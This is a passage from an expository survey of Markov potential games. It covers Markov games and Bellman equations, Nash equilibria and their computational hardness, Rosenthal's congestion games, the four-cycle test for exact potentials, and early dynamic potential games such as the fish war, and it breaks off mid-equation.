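# Markov potential games: the definition, the potential function and the relation to Markov teams

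## Markov games, policies and values

A Markov potential game is a game played over a number of steps, in a situation that changes as the players act, in which a single function of all the players' policies, called the potential, changes by exactly the amount that any player gains or loses by changing policy alone. This can hold even when the players have different interests and one earns more where another earns less. The potential is useful because it turns a problem with many objectives into a problem with one. When the players' policies maximise the potential, they form a Nash equilibrium, since no player can gain by changing policy alone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the design principle that decisions may stay with the separate players while one global function summarises their incentives. Economists first used the idea for games that are played once, and extending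 it to changing situations requires exact definitions of a policy and its value.

### The episodic game

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, now also called Markov games, in *Stochastic Games* (1953). According to *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019), this was the first general model of a game that unfolds over time. It extends the one-shot game by adding a changing state, and the Markov decision problem by adding more decision makers. Each choice affects both the current reward and the probabilities of the next state, so a player often has to weigh a good reward now against a better position later.

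The version with a fixed number of steps is the easiest to write down. Following Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, an episodic Markov game consists of

- m players, numbered i = 1, …, m;
- a finite set of S states, and for each player i a finite set of A_i actions;
- a number of steps H;
- transition probabilities P_h(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ when the players take the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_m) in state s at step h;
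- rewards r_{h,i}(s, a), a number between 0 and 1 for each player, step, state and joint action;
- a start state s₁.

At each step, all players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Each player then receives a reward, and the game moves to a random next state. The episode ends after step H. Assuming a single start state loses no generality, because a random start is equivalent to an extra first step in which the players' actions have no effect. The players' rewards may agree, conflict or be unrelated.

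The rest of this section uses a small example. Two players begin in state s₁, and each either invests or takes. A player who takes receives an immediate reward of 0.4, and a player who invests receives 0. If both invest, they move to a good state, where each receives 1 whatever they do. Otherwise they move to a bad state, where each receives 0 whatever they do. The game then ends, so H = 2.

### Policies and what they are worth

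A Markov policy π_i for player i gives, for each step h and state s, the probability π_{h,i}(a_i | s) of taking each action a_i. These probabilities do not depend on how play reached s. The policy is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action, and stochastic otherwise. Player i has A_i^(SH) deterministic policies, which is a very large number even for modest S and H.

A policy profile π = (π_1, …, π_m) lists one policy per player. Unless stated otherwise, it is a product policy, meaning that the players randomise independently given the state. The probability of a joint action is then the product of the individual probabilities, π_{h,1}(a_1 | s) × … × π_{h,m}(a_m | s). A correlated policy also allows joint action distributions that independent randomisation cannot produce, such as that of two drivers who coordinate through a traffic light both can see.

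The value of a profile to player i is the player's expected total reward,

V_i(π) = E_π[ r_{1,i}(s₁, a₁) + r_{2,i}(s₂, a₂) + … + r_{H,i}(s_H, a_H) ],

where s_h and a_h now stand for the state and joint action at step h, and the expectation runs over both the players' randomising and the random transitions. With rewards between 0 and 1 it lies between 0 and H. Nobody has to enumerate whole histories to compute it. Write V_{h,i}(s) for the expected reward still to come when play is in state s at step h, and set V_{H+1,i}(s) = 0, because nothing follows the last step. Then, working backwards,

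Q_{h,i}(s, a) = r_{h,i}(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1,i}(s′),

and V_{h,i}(s) is the average of Q_{h,i}(s, a) over the joint actions that the profile produces in s. These are the Bellman equations. The last of the numbers they yield, V_{1,i}(s₁), is V_i(π).

In the example, the good state is worth 1 to each player at the second step and the bad state is worth 0. If player 1 invests with probability p and player 2 with probability q, then V_1(π) = pq + 0.4(1 − p) and V_2(π) = pq + 0.4(1 − q). Each player's value therefore depends on both policies.

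### Best responses and equilibrium

Write π_−i for the policies of everybody except player i. A best response to π_−i is a policy that gives player i the highest value attainable while the others keep to π_−i. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every player's policy is a best response to the rest, so that no unilateral deviation, a change of policy by one player alone, pays. For inexact solutions Song and colleagues measure the largest gain that any single player could still make,

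gap(π) = max_i [ max_{π′_i} V_i(π′_i, π_−i) − V_i(π) ],

and π is an ε-Nash equilibrium if this gap is at most ε. Suppose that both players in the example toss a fair coin between investing and taking. Each then has a value of 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, and either could raise it to 0.5 by always investing. The coin tosses are a 0.05-Nash equilibrium and not an exact one.

Finding a best response is a much easier matter than finding an equilibrium, because the other players, once their policies stand still, are no different from weather. Zhang, Ren and Li (2021), in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, make this explicit with what they call an averaged Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is a Markov game with one player.) Take player i's reward for an action a_i in state s and average it over what the others might do there; do the same with the transition probabilities:

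r̄_i(s, a_i) = Σ_{a_−i} π_−i(a_−i | s) r_i(s, a_i, a_−i),

P̄_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ_{a_−i} π_−i(a_−i | s) P(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i).

In the episodic game, both also carry a step index. The remaining problem has states, one set of actions, rewards and transitions, and no opponents. In the example, player 1 faces a partner who invests with probability q, and chooses between a certain reward of 0.4 and a gamble that yields 1 with probability q.

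Player i can now find a deterministic best response by working backwards. In each state at the last step, the player picks an action with the highest averaged reward. At each earlier step, the player picks an action with the highest sum of averaged reward and expected future value. Randomising cannot improve on this, because a random choice is worth a weighted average of the values of the actions it mixes, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Memory does not help either, because the other players use Markov policies and so the current state contains everything that bears on the future. If they reacted to the history of play, the history would matter to player i too.

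A Markov game need not have a deterministic equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Each player has a deterministic best response to anything the opponent does, yet at every pair of deterministic choices one of the two wants to switch. The episodic game always has an equilibrium in stochastic policies. At the last step, each state is a one-shot game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. Once the resulting values are put into the step before, each state there is also a one-shot game, with Q_{h,i} as the payoffs.

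### The discounted form

Much of the literature on Markov potential games has no last step. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, works with an infinite horizon and discounted costs, as do many of the results he compares with his own, and he treats a paper on long-run average rewards as a move beyond the usual setting. Here the rewards and transitions are the same at every step, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards:

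V_i(π) = E_π[ r_i(s_0, a_0) + γ r_i(s_1, a_1) + γ² r_i(s_2, a_2) + … ].

Time steps in this form are conventionally counted from 0, so s_0 is the start state. The discount factor γ can express impatience. It can also be the probability that the game continues after each step rather than stopping, which is how Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) use it in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*. This second reading is close to Shapley's model, which required play to end with probability 1. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* notes this requirement and then drops it.

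Players in the discounted form normally use stationary policies, which depend on the state and not on the step. This is reasonable because the future looks the same from a given state whenever play reaches it. In an episodic game, the future also depends on how many steps remain. For example, investing is pointless at the last step, though it makes sense one step earlier.

| | Episodic form | Discounted form |
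|---|---|---|
| Length of play | H steps | no fixed end |
| Policy of player i | a rule for each step and state | one rule for each state |
| Deterministic policies of player i | A_i^(SH) | A_i^S |
| V_i(π) | expected sum of H rewards | expected sum of discounted rewards |
| Range of V_i(π) for rewards from 0 to 1 | 0 to H | 0 to 1/(1 − γ) |

From here on, the symbols π, π_−i and V_i(π) apply to both forms, and V_i(π) is the value from the start of play. If a discounted game starts in a random state, V_i(π) averages over that state. When the starting state matters, V_i(π, s) denotes the value from s.

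The argument about best responses still works after this change, though there is no last step from which to work backwards. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, observes that a player whose opponents all use stationary strategies faces a Markov decision process, and proves a theorem of Blackwell's for that case. Any guess at the value of each state can be improved by looking one step ahead and choosing the best action. After this operation, two different guesses are at most γ times as far apart as before, so repeating it leads to a single set of values that the operation leaves unchanged. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state then gives a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every state.

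Shapley proved that two players with exactly opposed interests have optimal stationary strategies, and Fink extended the existence of stationary equilibria to many players with arbitrary rewards, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022). *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) also credits Takahashi with the extension.

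Leonardos and colleagues require that no player can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state, a condition that Deng and colleagues call Markov perfect equilibrium. The episodic definition above imposes this condition only at s₁, so it allows suboptimal behaviour in states that play never reaches, including threats that a player would not want to carry out. The two definitions coincide for discounted games in which every state has a positive chance of occurring under every profile, as Zhang and colleagues assume.

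### Why general Markov games are hard

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same value, which is called the value of the game. With general rewards, equilibria can differ in value. In the investing example, both players invest and receive 1 each in one equilibrium, and both take and receive 0.4 each in another. In a third, both invest with probability 0.4 and expect 0.4 each. A method that finds an equilibrium may therefore find a poor one, and players who aim for different equilibria may not reach an equilibrium at all.

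Computing even one equilibrium is also hard. Deng and colleagues proved that approximating a Markov perfect equilibrium of a discounted game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but a fast general algorithm for the hardest of them seems unlikely. The problem is PPAD-hard because a game with one state and γ = 0 is a one-shot game, where finding a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-hard. It also belongs to PPAD, so adding states and future rewards does not move it into a harder class. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, showed that the problem remains PPAD-hard when at most one player acts in each state, so the hardness does not depend on simultaneous choice.

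A different obstacle appears when the rewards are unknown and must be learned by playing. Thirty players with two actions each have 60 individual actions but 2^30 joint actions, more than a billion, and each joint action may have its own rewards. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some fixed error ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game with m players takes, in the worst case, a number of payoff queries that grows exponentially in m. Each query names a joint action and returns its rewards. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) reviews the earlier results, which covered exact equilibria, then a stricter kind of approximate equilibrium, and then the same ε-Nash problem with a slightly weaker bound, 2^Ω(m/log m). Song and colleagues extend Rubinstein's bound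 to Markov games by treating the one-shot game as a Markov game with H = 1 and S = 1. The bound holds even with two actions per player and noise-free rewards.

The bound concerns the worst game of a given size, and Song and colleagues avoid it in two ways. First, they seek a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. The players follow a correlated policy, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it and play something else. Their algorithm learns such an equilibrium to within ε in roughly H⁵ S A_max / ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where A_max is the largest number of actions any player has. This number doesn't depend on the number of joint actions, but the players need a shared source of randomness. Second, they keep the Nash equilibrium and the independent players but consider only games whose rewards and transitions admit a potential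 function.

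## Potential functions in one-shot games, 1973 to 1996

A one-shot game has no states, so the joint action a alone determines each player's payoff, u_i(a). In 1973 Robert Rosenthal found a potential for a broad class of these games. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, the same Shapley who had introduced stochastic games, turned the technique behind Rosenthal's result into a general definition. Related work predates the term "potential game". *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) lists applications that include genetic competition, which Fisher studied in 1930, and road traffic, which Beckmann and his co-authors analysed in 1956.

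### Rosenthal's congestion games

In a congestion game, the players draw on a common stock of resources, such as roads. An action is a set of resources, for instance the stretches of road that make up a route. When k players use resource e, each of them pays a cost c_e(k), which depends on how many users there are and not on who they are. If n_e(a) players use e under the joint action a, player i pays in total

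C_i(a) = Σ_{e ∈ a_i} c_e(n_e(a)).

Rosenthal's potential adds up, for each resource, the cost at one user, at two users and so on up to the present number:

R(a) = Σ_e [ c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(n_e(a)) ].

Suppose that player i switches from a_i to another set a′_i while the other players keep their choices. Resources in both sets keep the same number of users, so their terms do not change. On each resource that the player leaves, the number of users falls by one and the sum loses its last term, c_e(n_e(a)), which was the player's cost there. On each resource that the player joins, the sum gains the term c_e(n_e(a) + 1), which is the player's cost there after the switch. The change in R is therefore the player's new total cost minus the old one.

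If the players arrive one at a time and each incurs the costs at the moment of arrival, these costs add up to R(a) in any order, because the kth user of a resource e always incurs c_e(k). The last player to arrive incurs its full cost under a, and any player could be last.

Three drivers must each cross a river by bridge or tunnel. The bridge takes 10 minutes with one car on it, 20 with two and 30 with three. The tunnel takes 22 minutes with one car, 24 with two and 26 with three.

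| Cars on bridge / in tunnel | Minutes per bridge driver | Minutes per tunnel driver | R | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 30 | – | 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 | 90 |
| 2 / 1 | 20 | 22 | 10 + 20 + 22 = 52 | 62 |
| 1 / 2 | 10 | 24 | 10 + 22 + 24 = 56 | 58 |
| 0 / 3 | – | 26 | 22 + 24 + 26 = 72 | 78 |

If all three drivers are on the bridge, one who moves to the tunnel saves 8 minutes, and R falls by 8. A second driver who followed would lose 4 minutes, and R would rise by 4. Two cars on the bridge and one in the tunnel is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and R is lowest there. Total driving time is lowest in the next row, with one car on the bridge and two in the tunnel. The second driver's move would make that driver's trip 4 minutes longer and the other tunnel user's 2 minutes longer, but the remaining bridge user's trip would be 10 minutes shorter. The change in R includes only the second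 driver's own 4 minutes.

The derivation requires users to be interchangeable, but it doesn't require costs to rise with use. If a truck takes up the room of two cars, the costs on arrival add up to c(1) + c(3) when a car arrives before the truck and c(2) + c(3) when the truck arrives first, so the sum depends on the order of arrival. According to *Representation of finite games as network congestion games*, congestion games on a network can represent every finite game, including games with no potential, once the users differ in weight or in their cost functions.

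### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

Monderer and Shapley dropped the resources and kept the property. A function φ of the joint action is an exact potential if

φ(a′_i, a_−i) − φ(a_i, a_−i) = u_i(a′_i, a_−i) − u_i(a_i, a_−i)

for every player i, every two actions of that player and every choice a_−i by the others. In a congestion game the payoffs are the costs with a minus sign, and φ = −R. Weaker kinds of potential relax the equality:

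- A weighted potential satisfies it after multiplication of the left side by a positive weight w_i, which may differ between players but not between actions.
- An ordinal potential rises under a unilateral deviation exactly when the deviating player's payoff rises.
- A generalised ordinal potential rises whenever that payoff rises, but may also rise when it does not.

Every exact potential is a weighted one, every weighted potential is ordinal, and every ordinal potential is a generalised ordinal one.

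Two exact potentials of the same game differ only by a constant, because changing the players' actions one at a time can turn any joint action into any other, and the payoffs determine the change in φ at each step. Sandholm uses this reasoning to construct φ by giving it any value at one joint action, reaching each of the others through unilateral deviations, and adding the deviating player's payoff gain at each step. Ordinal potentials are far less constrained, since any increasing transformation of one is also an ordinal potential.

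In a finite game, φ reaches its maximum at some joint action. A profitable deviation from there would have to raise φ further, which is impossible, so every finite game with a potential of any of these kinds has a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. Other equilibria may have a lower φ, since an equilibrium only requires that no single player can raise φ. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) gives a stronger result for exact potentials, that the game has the same equilibria as the game in which every player receives φ.

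The potential also helps explain how players might reach an equilibrium. Suppose they change their actions one at a time, in any order, and only when the player making the change gains from it. Each change raises φ, so no joint action can recur, and because there are finitely many joint actions, the process must stop. It can stop only at an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing their own action. Monderer and Shapley called this the finite improvement property. If three drivers all start in the tunnel, they reach an equilibrium in two steps. One moves to the bridge and saves 16 minutes, then another follows and saves 4. The drivers don't need to know φ or one another's travel times.

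This guarantee applies only when one driver moves at a time. If all three drivers switched from the bridge to the tunnel together, each would save 4 minutes, yet R would rise from 60 to 72. Each could then cross the empty bridge alone in 10 minutes, but if all three went back, they would be where they started.

The finite improvement property implies a generalised ordinal potential. Let φ(a) be the number of joint actions from which some chain of improving moves leads to a. If b improves on a for the player who moves, every chain that reaches a extends to b, so every joint action counted in φ(a) is also counted in φ(b). φ(b) also includes a itself, which φ(a) excludes because no chain returns to its start. Hence φ(b) exceeds φ(a). *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (2026) extends the idea to functions that need to rise only along the best available improvements,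 or only along at least one improving move from each joint action that is not an equilibrium. Even the last condition guarantees a pure equilibrium in a finite game.

An exact potential still works when players randomise their actions independently, but an ordinal potential may not. With an exact potential, a player's switch between actions changes φ and that player's payoff by the same amount for each fixed choice by the others, so the expected changes are also equal. An ordinal potential matches only the signs of the changes, and the sign of an expected change also depends on their sizes.

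### The four-cycle test

Monderer and Shapley also showed how to decide from the payoffs alone whether a game has an exact potential. They considered closed paths, which are sequences of unilateral deviations that return to their starting point, and added up the deviating player's gain at each step. An exact potential φ exists if and only if this sum is zero for every closed path. If φ exists, each gain equals the change in φ, so the gains cancel when the path returns to its start. It is enough to check closed paths of four moves, in which two players each switch to another action and back.

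Fix everyone except players i and j. Write G_i(y) for what player i gains by moving from x to x′ when j plays y, and G_j(x) for what player j gains by moving from y to y′ when i plays x. The path (x, y) → (x′, y) → (x′, y′) → (x, y′) → (x, y) passes the test if

G_i(y) + G_j(x′) − G_i(y′) − G_j(x) = 0.

Rearranging gives G_i(y′) − G_i(y) = G_j(x′) − G_j(x). Player j's switch must change player i's gain from switching by the same amount as player i's switch changes player j's gain, though the players may want quite different things.

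It remains to show that four-move paths are enough. *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) states the condition in terms of order: when two players each make one move, their combined gain is the same whoever goes first. Fix a starting joint action and take any path from it to a joint action a. Swapping neighbouring moves by different players leaves the total gain unchanged, so the moves can be reordered with all of player 1's first, then all of player 2's, and so on. The gains from one player's successive moves add up to the gain from a single move between that player's first and last actions. Every path to a therefore has the same total gain, and φ(a) can be defined as that total. A further move by player i adds exactly that player's gain to φ, so φ is an exact potential.

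In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D). In this example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. From (C, C), player 1 defects and gains 2, then player 2 defects and gains 1, then player 1 returns to cooperation and loses 1, and finally player 2 does the same and loses 2. These changes sum to 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0. With two players and two actions each, this is the only cycle to check, so an exact potential exists. If the potential is 0 at (C, C), adding up the gains from there gives 2 where one player defects and 3 at (D, D).

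In matching pennies with a stake of 1, player 1 wins when the coins match and player 2 wins when they differ. If both coins start on heads, player 2 gains 2 by switching to tails, player 1 gains 2 by switching to tails as well, player 2 gains 2 by switching back, and player 1 gains 2 by returning to heads. These gains sum to 8 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential. Since every move around the loop is an improvement, it has no ordinal or generalised ordinal potential either.

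*Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) shows that every symmetric game with two players and two actions has an exact potential, so the dilemma has one whatever its particular symmetric payoffs. In these games, both players' gains from switching depend on the opponent's action in the same way, so the four gains around a cycle of switches cancel in pairs. Symmetry is not enough when there are three actions, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and player 1 starts with rock against player 2's paper. Player 1 switches to paper, player 2 to scissors, player 1 back to rock and player 2 back to paper. Their gains are 1, 1, 2 and 2, which sum to 6 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential.

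Small changes to the dilemma can remove one kind of potential and leave another. If player 1's payoff for defecting alone rises from 5 to 6, the sum around the loop becomes 1, so the game no longer has an exact potential. It still has a weighted potential, with weight 2 for player 1 and weight 1 for player 2, where φ is 0 at (C, C), 1.5 when only player 1 defects, 2 when only player 2 defects and 2.5 at (D, D). If the payoff falls to 4 instead, player 1 gains 1 by defecting whatever player 2 does, while player 2's gain still depends on player 1's action. No weighted potential exists in that case, but the old values 0, 2, 2, 3 still form an ordinal potential because defecting always raises the defector's payoff.

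Games often fail the test because one player affects another's incentives without being affected in return. Candogan and colleagues describe three players who each choose one of two roads. The first loses 2 for every other player on the same road, the second cares only about avoiding the third, and the third wants to be on the same road as the second. The second player's choice changes the first's incentives, but the first's choice does not affect the second's, so the test fails for that pair. It also fails for the second and third, who are playing a kind of matching pennies. Candogan and colleagues prove that any finite game splits uniquely into a potential part, a part that has no effect on incentives, and a "harmonic" part made of circular incentives. Matching pennies and the ordinary rock-paper-scissors game have no potential part.

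Two players with ten actions each have 2,025 loops of four moves, but not all of them need to be checked. Sandholm reports that Hino, in unpublished work from 2009, numbered each player's actions and showed that checking loops between neighbouring actions is enough, because the larger loops are sums of these. This leaves 81 equations, the same number that *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* obtains from Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. More recent criteria still rely on the four-move result, including the one in *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (2024), which reduces the problem to equalities for pairs of players.

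With many players, even the shorter list is too long to check. Thirty players with two actions each leave about 117 billion equations by Sandholm's count. For games of that size, one has to derive the potential from the form of the payoffs, as Rosenthal did. Sandholm cites a 2000 theorem by Ui that gives the required form. A game has an exact potential if and only if groups of players can be assigned terms, each depending only on the group's members' actions, so that every player's payoff is the sum of the terms for the groups that player belongs to. The potential is the sum of all the groups' terms, each counted once.

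Competing firms are an example. Suppose that firm i produces a quantity q_i at cost k_i(q_i), and that all firms sell at the price A − B(q_1 + … + q_m). Firm i's profit is

A q_i − B q_i² − k_i(q_i) − Σ_{j ≠ i} B q_i q_j.

The first three terms involve only firm i, and each of the others involves a pair of firms. The potential contains the individual terms of all the firms and the term −B q_i q_j once for each pair. It exists even though each firm would like its rivals to produce less.

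The test uses only payoffs and unilateral moves, so it also applies when whole policies replace actions and values replace payoffs.

### The common part and the dummy term

Let φ be an exact potential and subtract it from player i's payoff. If player i changes action, u_i and φ change by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. It can depend only on what the others do, and therefore

u_i(a) = φ(a) + d_i(a_−i).

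Conversely, any game with payoffs of this form has φ as an exact potential, because d_i drops out of every comparison that player i makes. *Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* characterises potential games in these terms, through coordination games, in which all players receive the same payoff, and dummy games, in which no player's own action matters to that player. The term d_i is accordingly the dummy term. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 3 if the opponent cooperates and −2 if not:

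| Joint action | Payoffs | φ | Dummy term of player 1 | Dummy term of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C, D | 0, 5 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| D, C | 5, 0 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| D, D | 1, 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 |

Adding a constant to φ lowers all the dummy terms by that constant, so only the difference of 5 between them is meaningful. This difference is the amount by which a player who defects lowers the opponent's dummy term. When player 1 defects from mutual cooperation, φ rises by 2 for both players, but player 2's dummy term falls by 5, so player 2 loses 3 overall.

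The split also connects exact potential games to Rosenthal's congestion games. Rosenthal's derivation shows that every congestion game has an exact potential. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game, and *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered*, by Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues, gives an easier proof. One construction of the congestion game uses two kinds of resource, which carry benefits instead of costs.

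The construction represents the common part with one resource for each joint action b. Player i uses this resource when playing b_i, so all m players use it only when they play b. Each user's payoff from it is φ(b) if all m players use it and zero otherwise. For the dummy terms, there is one resource for each player i and each combination b_−i of the others' actions. Player i always uses it, and every other player j uses it except when playing b_j. Player i is therefore its only user exactly when the others play b_−i. The payoff from it is d_i(b_−i) for a lone user and zero if there are more users.

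The prisoner's dilemma needs eight such resources, four of each sort. At mutual defection, player 1 receives 3 from the resource for (D, D) and −2 from the resource that player 2 does not use when defecting, for the correct total of 1. The resources are bookkeeping devices, unlike roads, since their benefits jump from zero to φ(b) when the last user arrives. But the equivalence means that Rosenthal's class contains every finite game with an exact potential, even though it looks like a special model of traffic.

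The table also shows that a potential does not measure welfare. The two payoffs sum to 6 under mutual cooperation, 5 when one player defects and 2 under mutual defection, while φ rises from 0 to 2 to 3. The maximum of φ is at mutual defection, the only equilibrium, because each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. Yet both players would be better off under mutual cooperation.

If both dummy terms are set to zero, each player receives φ itself, and both get 3 at mutual defection, which is better for each of them than any other outcome. Every incentive is the same as in the dilemma, but the players' interests no longer conflict. This second game is the one-shot case of a game with shared rewards. The two games cannot be told apart from φ alone, although mutual defection is the best outcome in the second game and is worse for both players than mutual cooperation in the dilemma.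 Candogan and colleagues prove a related general result, that altering only the part of the payoffs that doesn't affect incentives can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, those that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off.

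## First attempts to carry potentials into dynamic games, 2006 to 2020

In each state of a Markov game, the immediate rewards define a one-shot game called the stage game. Suppose that every stage game has an exact potential φ(s, a), called a stage potential. A natural way to look for an equilibrium of the whole game is to give every player φ as the reward and find the policies that maximise its expected sum. This is an optimal control problem in which a single decision maker chooses every player's actions, so standard methods for Markov decision processes apply. Between 2006 and 2020, several authors looked for conditions under which the solution to this problem is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

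The difficulty lies in the dummy term. Player i's reward in each state splits into φ(s, a) + d_i(s, a_−i), as in any one-shot potential game, so in the discounted form

V_i(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t) ] + E_π[ Σ_t γ^t d_i(s_t, a_−i,t) ].

The first sum is the objective of the control problem. Player i's current action cannot affect the dummy term in the current state, but it influences which states come next, and the later dummy terms depend on those states and on the other players' actions in them. If the second sum stays the same under every unilateral deviation, the first sum is a potential for the whole game. How hard it is to keep the second sum fixed depends on the policies the players may use.

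### Plans and rules

An open-loop policy is a fixed plan that lists an action for each of steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, which the player carries out whatever happens. A closed-loop policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, so Markov policies are closed-loop. For a single player with deterministic transitions, the best plan is as good as the best rule, because the player can foresee every state. When transitions are random, a plan cannot adapt to them. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (Valcarcel Macua, Zazo and Zazo, 2018) explains that with several players, plans and rules generally lead to different equilibria even when transitions are deterministic. When the others follow rules, a player who considers deviating must take into account how the others, following their rules, will respond to the changed state.

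One of their examples is the great fish war, a model Levhari and Mirman published in 1980. In the two-country version, the state s_t is a shared stock of fish. Country i catches a_i and receives a reward of log a_i, and the remaining fish grow to s_{t+1} = (s_t − a_1 − a_2)^κ, with κ between 0 and 1. Let κγ = 0.5.

Suppose first that each country commits to a plan of catches. If country 1 changes its plan, country 2's catches stay the same, so the discounted sum of log a_1 + log a_2 changes by exactly as much as country 1's payoff. This sum is therefore a potential. At its maximum, each country catches a quarter of the stock at every step. Since the potential here is also the sum of the two countries' payoffs, this equilibrium maximises their joint payoff.

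Now suppose each country follows a rule of catching a share w_i of whatever stock it finds. If both catch a quarter, country 1 does better by catching three eighths. Any fish it leaves raise the next stock, but country 2 catches a quarter of the increase, so saving fish is worth less than under fixed plans. In equilibrium, each country catches a third.

Valcarcel Macua and his co-authors find a potential for these rules too. Country i's reward is log s + log w_i, and the function

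J = log s + log w_1 + log w_2

exceeds it by the logarithm of the other country's share, which is the same whatever the stock. The earlier function, log a_1 + log a_2, becomes 2 log s + log w_1 + log w_2 and so counts the stock twice. Within a single state the difference between the two functions is a constant, so both are valid stage potentials. Over time they define different control problems, and only J leads to the equilibrium in rules.

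*Towards An Analytical Framework for Dynamic Potential Games* (Guo and Zhang, 2023) states the general principle that a broader class of policies places stricter requirements on rewards and transitions. A potential has to match every deviation against everything the other players might do, and they can do more with rules than with plans.

### Lakes, auxiliary games and Euler equations

*The stochastic lake game*, published by O'Donnell and Dechert in 2006, was an early application from environmental economics. It models communities around a shallow lake. Rain washes their fertiliser into the water, and the amount of rainfall is random. The state is the phosphorus accumulated in the lake, which can settle in a clean or a polluted condition depending on which side of a threshold it starts. O'Donnell and Dechert constructed a potential, which left them with one control problem to solve numerically,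 and studied how the threshold moves as rainfall becomes more variable.

In *The Thin Green Line* (Dechert, McDonald and O'Donnell, 2008), a community that discharges a_i into a lake with phosphorus level s receives log a_i − ks². If several communities with the same k share one lake, the function Σ_j log a_j − ks² differs from each community's payoff only by the logarithms of the others' discharges. When the others follow fixed plans, the community cannot change that difference, so the function is a potential.

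Dechert and his co-authors describe this as a method for finding open-loop equilibria, but they repeat Dechert's earlier argument that it also yields closed-loop equilibria. The argument is that dynamic programming finds the best action in every state, so its solution is already a rule. But such a rule need not be a closed-loop equilibrium. In the fish war, dynamic programming applied to log a_1 + log a_2 produces the rule "catch a quarter", and each country would deviate from it if the other followed it.

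Potters, Raghavan and Tijs (2009), in *Pure equilibrium strategies for stochastic games via potential functions*, avoided the problem by looking for a potential in a different place. In some discounted stochastic games, one can find an equilibrium by solving one or a few one-shot "auxiliary" games. If these have potentials, the stochastic game has an equilibrium in deterministic stationary policies, which are closed-loop. One class they covered has separable rewards, r_i(s, a) = c_i(s) + ρ_i(a), and transition probabilities P(s′ | a) that do not depend on the current state. If the players use the same joint action a in every state, the auxiliary payoff is

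ρ_i(a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | a) c_i(s′),

which adds to the immediate effect of a its effect on the value of the next state. A pure equilibrium of this one-shot game, played in every state, is an equilibrium of the stochastic game. They also covered zero-sum games with two players, and games in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are sums of terms that each depend on one player's action. In that last class a player's gain from switching does not depend on what the others are doing at that moment, so the four-cycle test holds automatically. The approach is sound because the auxiliary payoffs include the future, but it requires special transitions.

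Jason Marden's *State Based Potential Games* (2012) had a different purpose, to help design distributed control systems. Marden requires a stage potential that also does not fall when the players repeat their actions and only the state changes. The players respond only to their immediate rewards, so they ignore how their actions affect later dummy terms. In *Dynamic Potential Games with Constraints* (2015), Zazo, Valcarcel Macua and colleagues distinguish such models from their own, in which players maximise long-run reward.

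In *Discrete–Time Stochastic Control and Dynamic Potential Games*, González-Sánchez and Hernández-Lerma (2013) defined a dynamic potential game as a game for which solving a single control problem yields Nash equilibria. To identify such games, they studied the inverse problem of recovering an objective from behaviour that is optimal for it. Their chapter *Dynamic Games* places the stochastic lake game in one of the resulting classes. Their main tool is the Euler equation, which means that at an optimum a player cannot gain by slightly changing the state at one step while keeping the other states fixed.

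To use the equation, one first rewrites the actions in terms of the current and next states. In the fish war, for example, the total catch is s_t − s_{t+1}^(1/κ). One then guesses a form for the policies and checks whether it satisfies the equation for every player. Valcarcel Macua and his co-authors list four drawbacks: the transition function may have no inverse, constraints on the actions need separate treatment, the rewards must be concave for the equations to guarantee an equilibrium, and a wrong guess yields not even an approximate answer. Mguni (2020), in *Stochastic Potential Games*, also considers the concavity and invertibility requirements restrictive.

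### Potentials from derivatives

Zazo and his co-authors removed the need for an inverse and allowed constraints, such as a limited battery or the capacity of a communication link. They covered open-loop policies and transitions without chance. Their conditions rest on the calculus version of the closed-path test. For a one-shot game with continuous actions and smooth payoffs, an exact potential exists if

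∂²u_i / ∂a_i ∂a_j = ∂²u_j / ∂a_i ∂a_j

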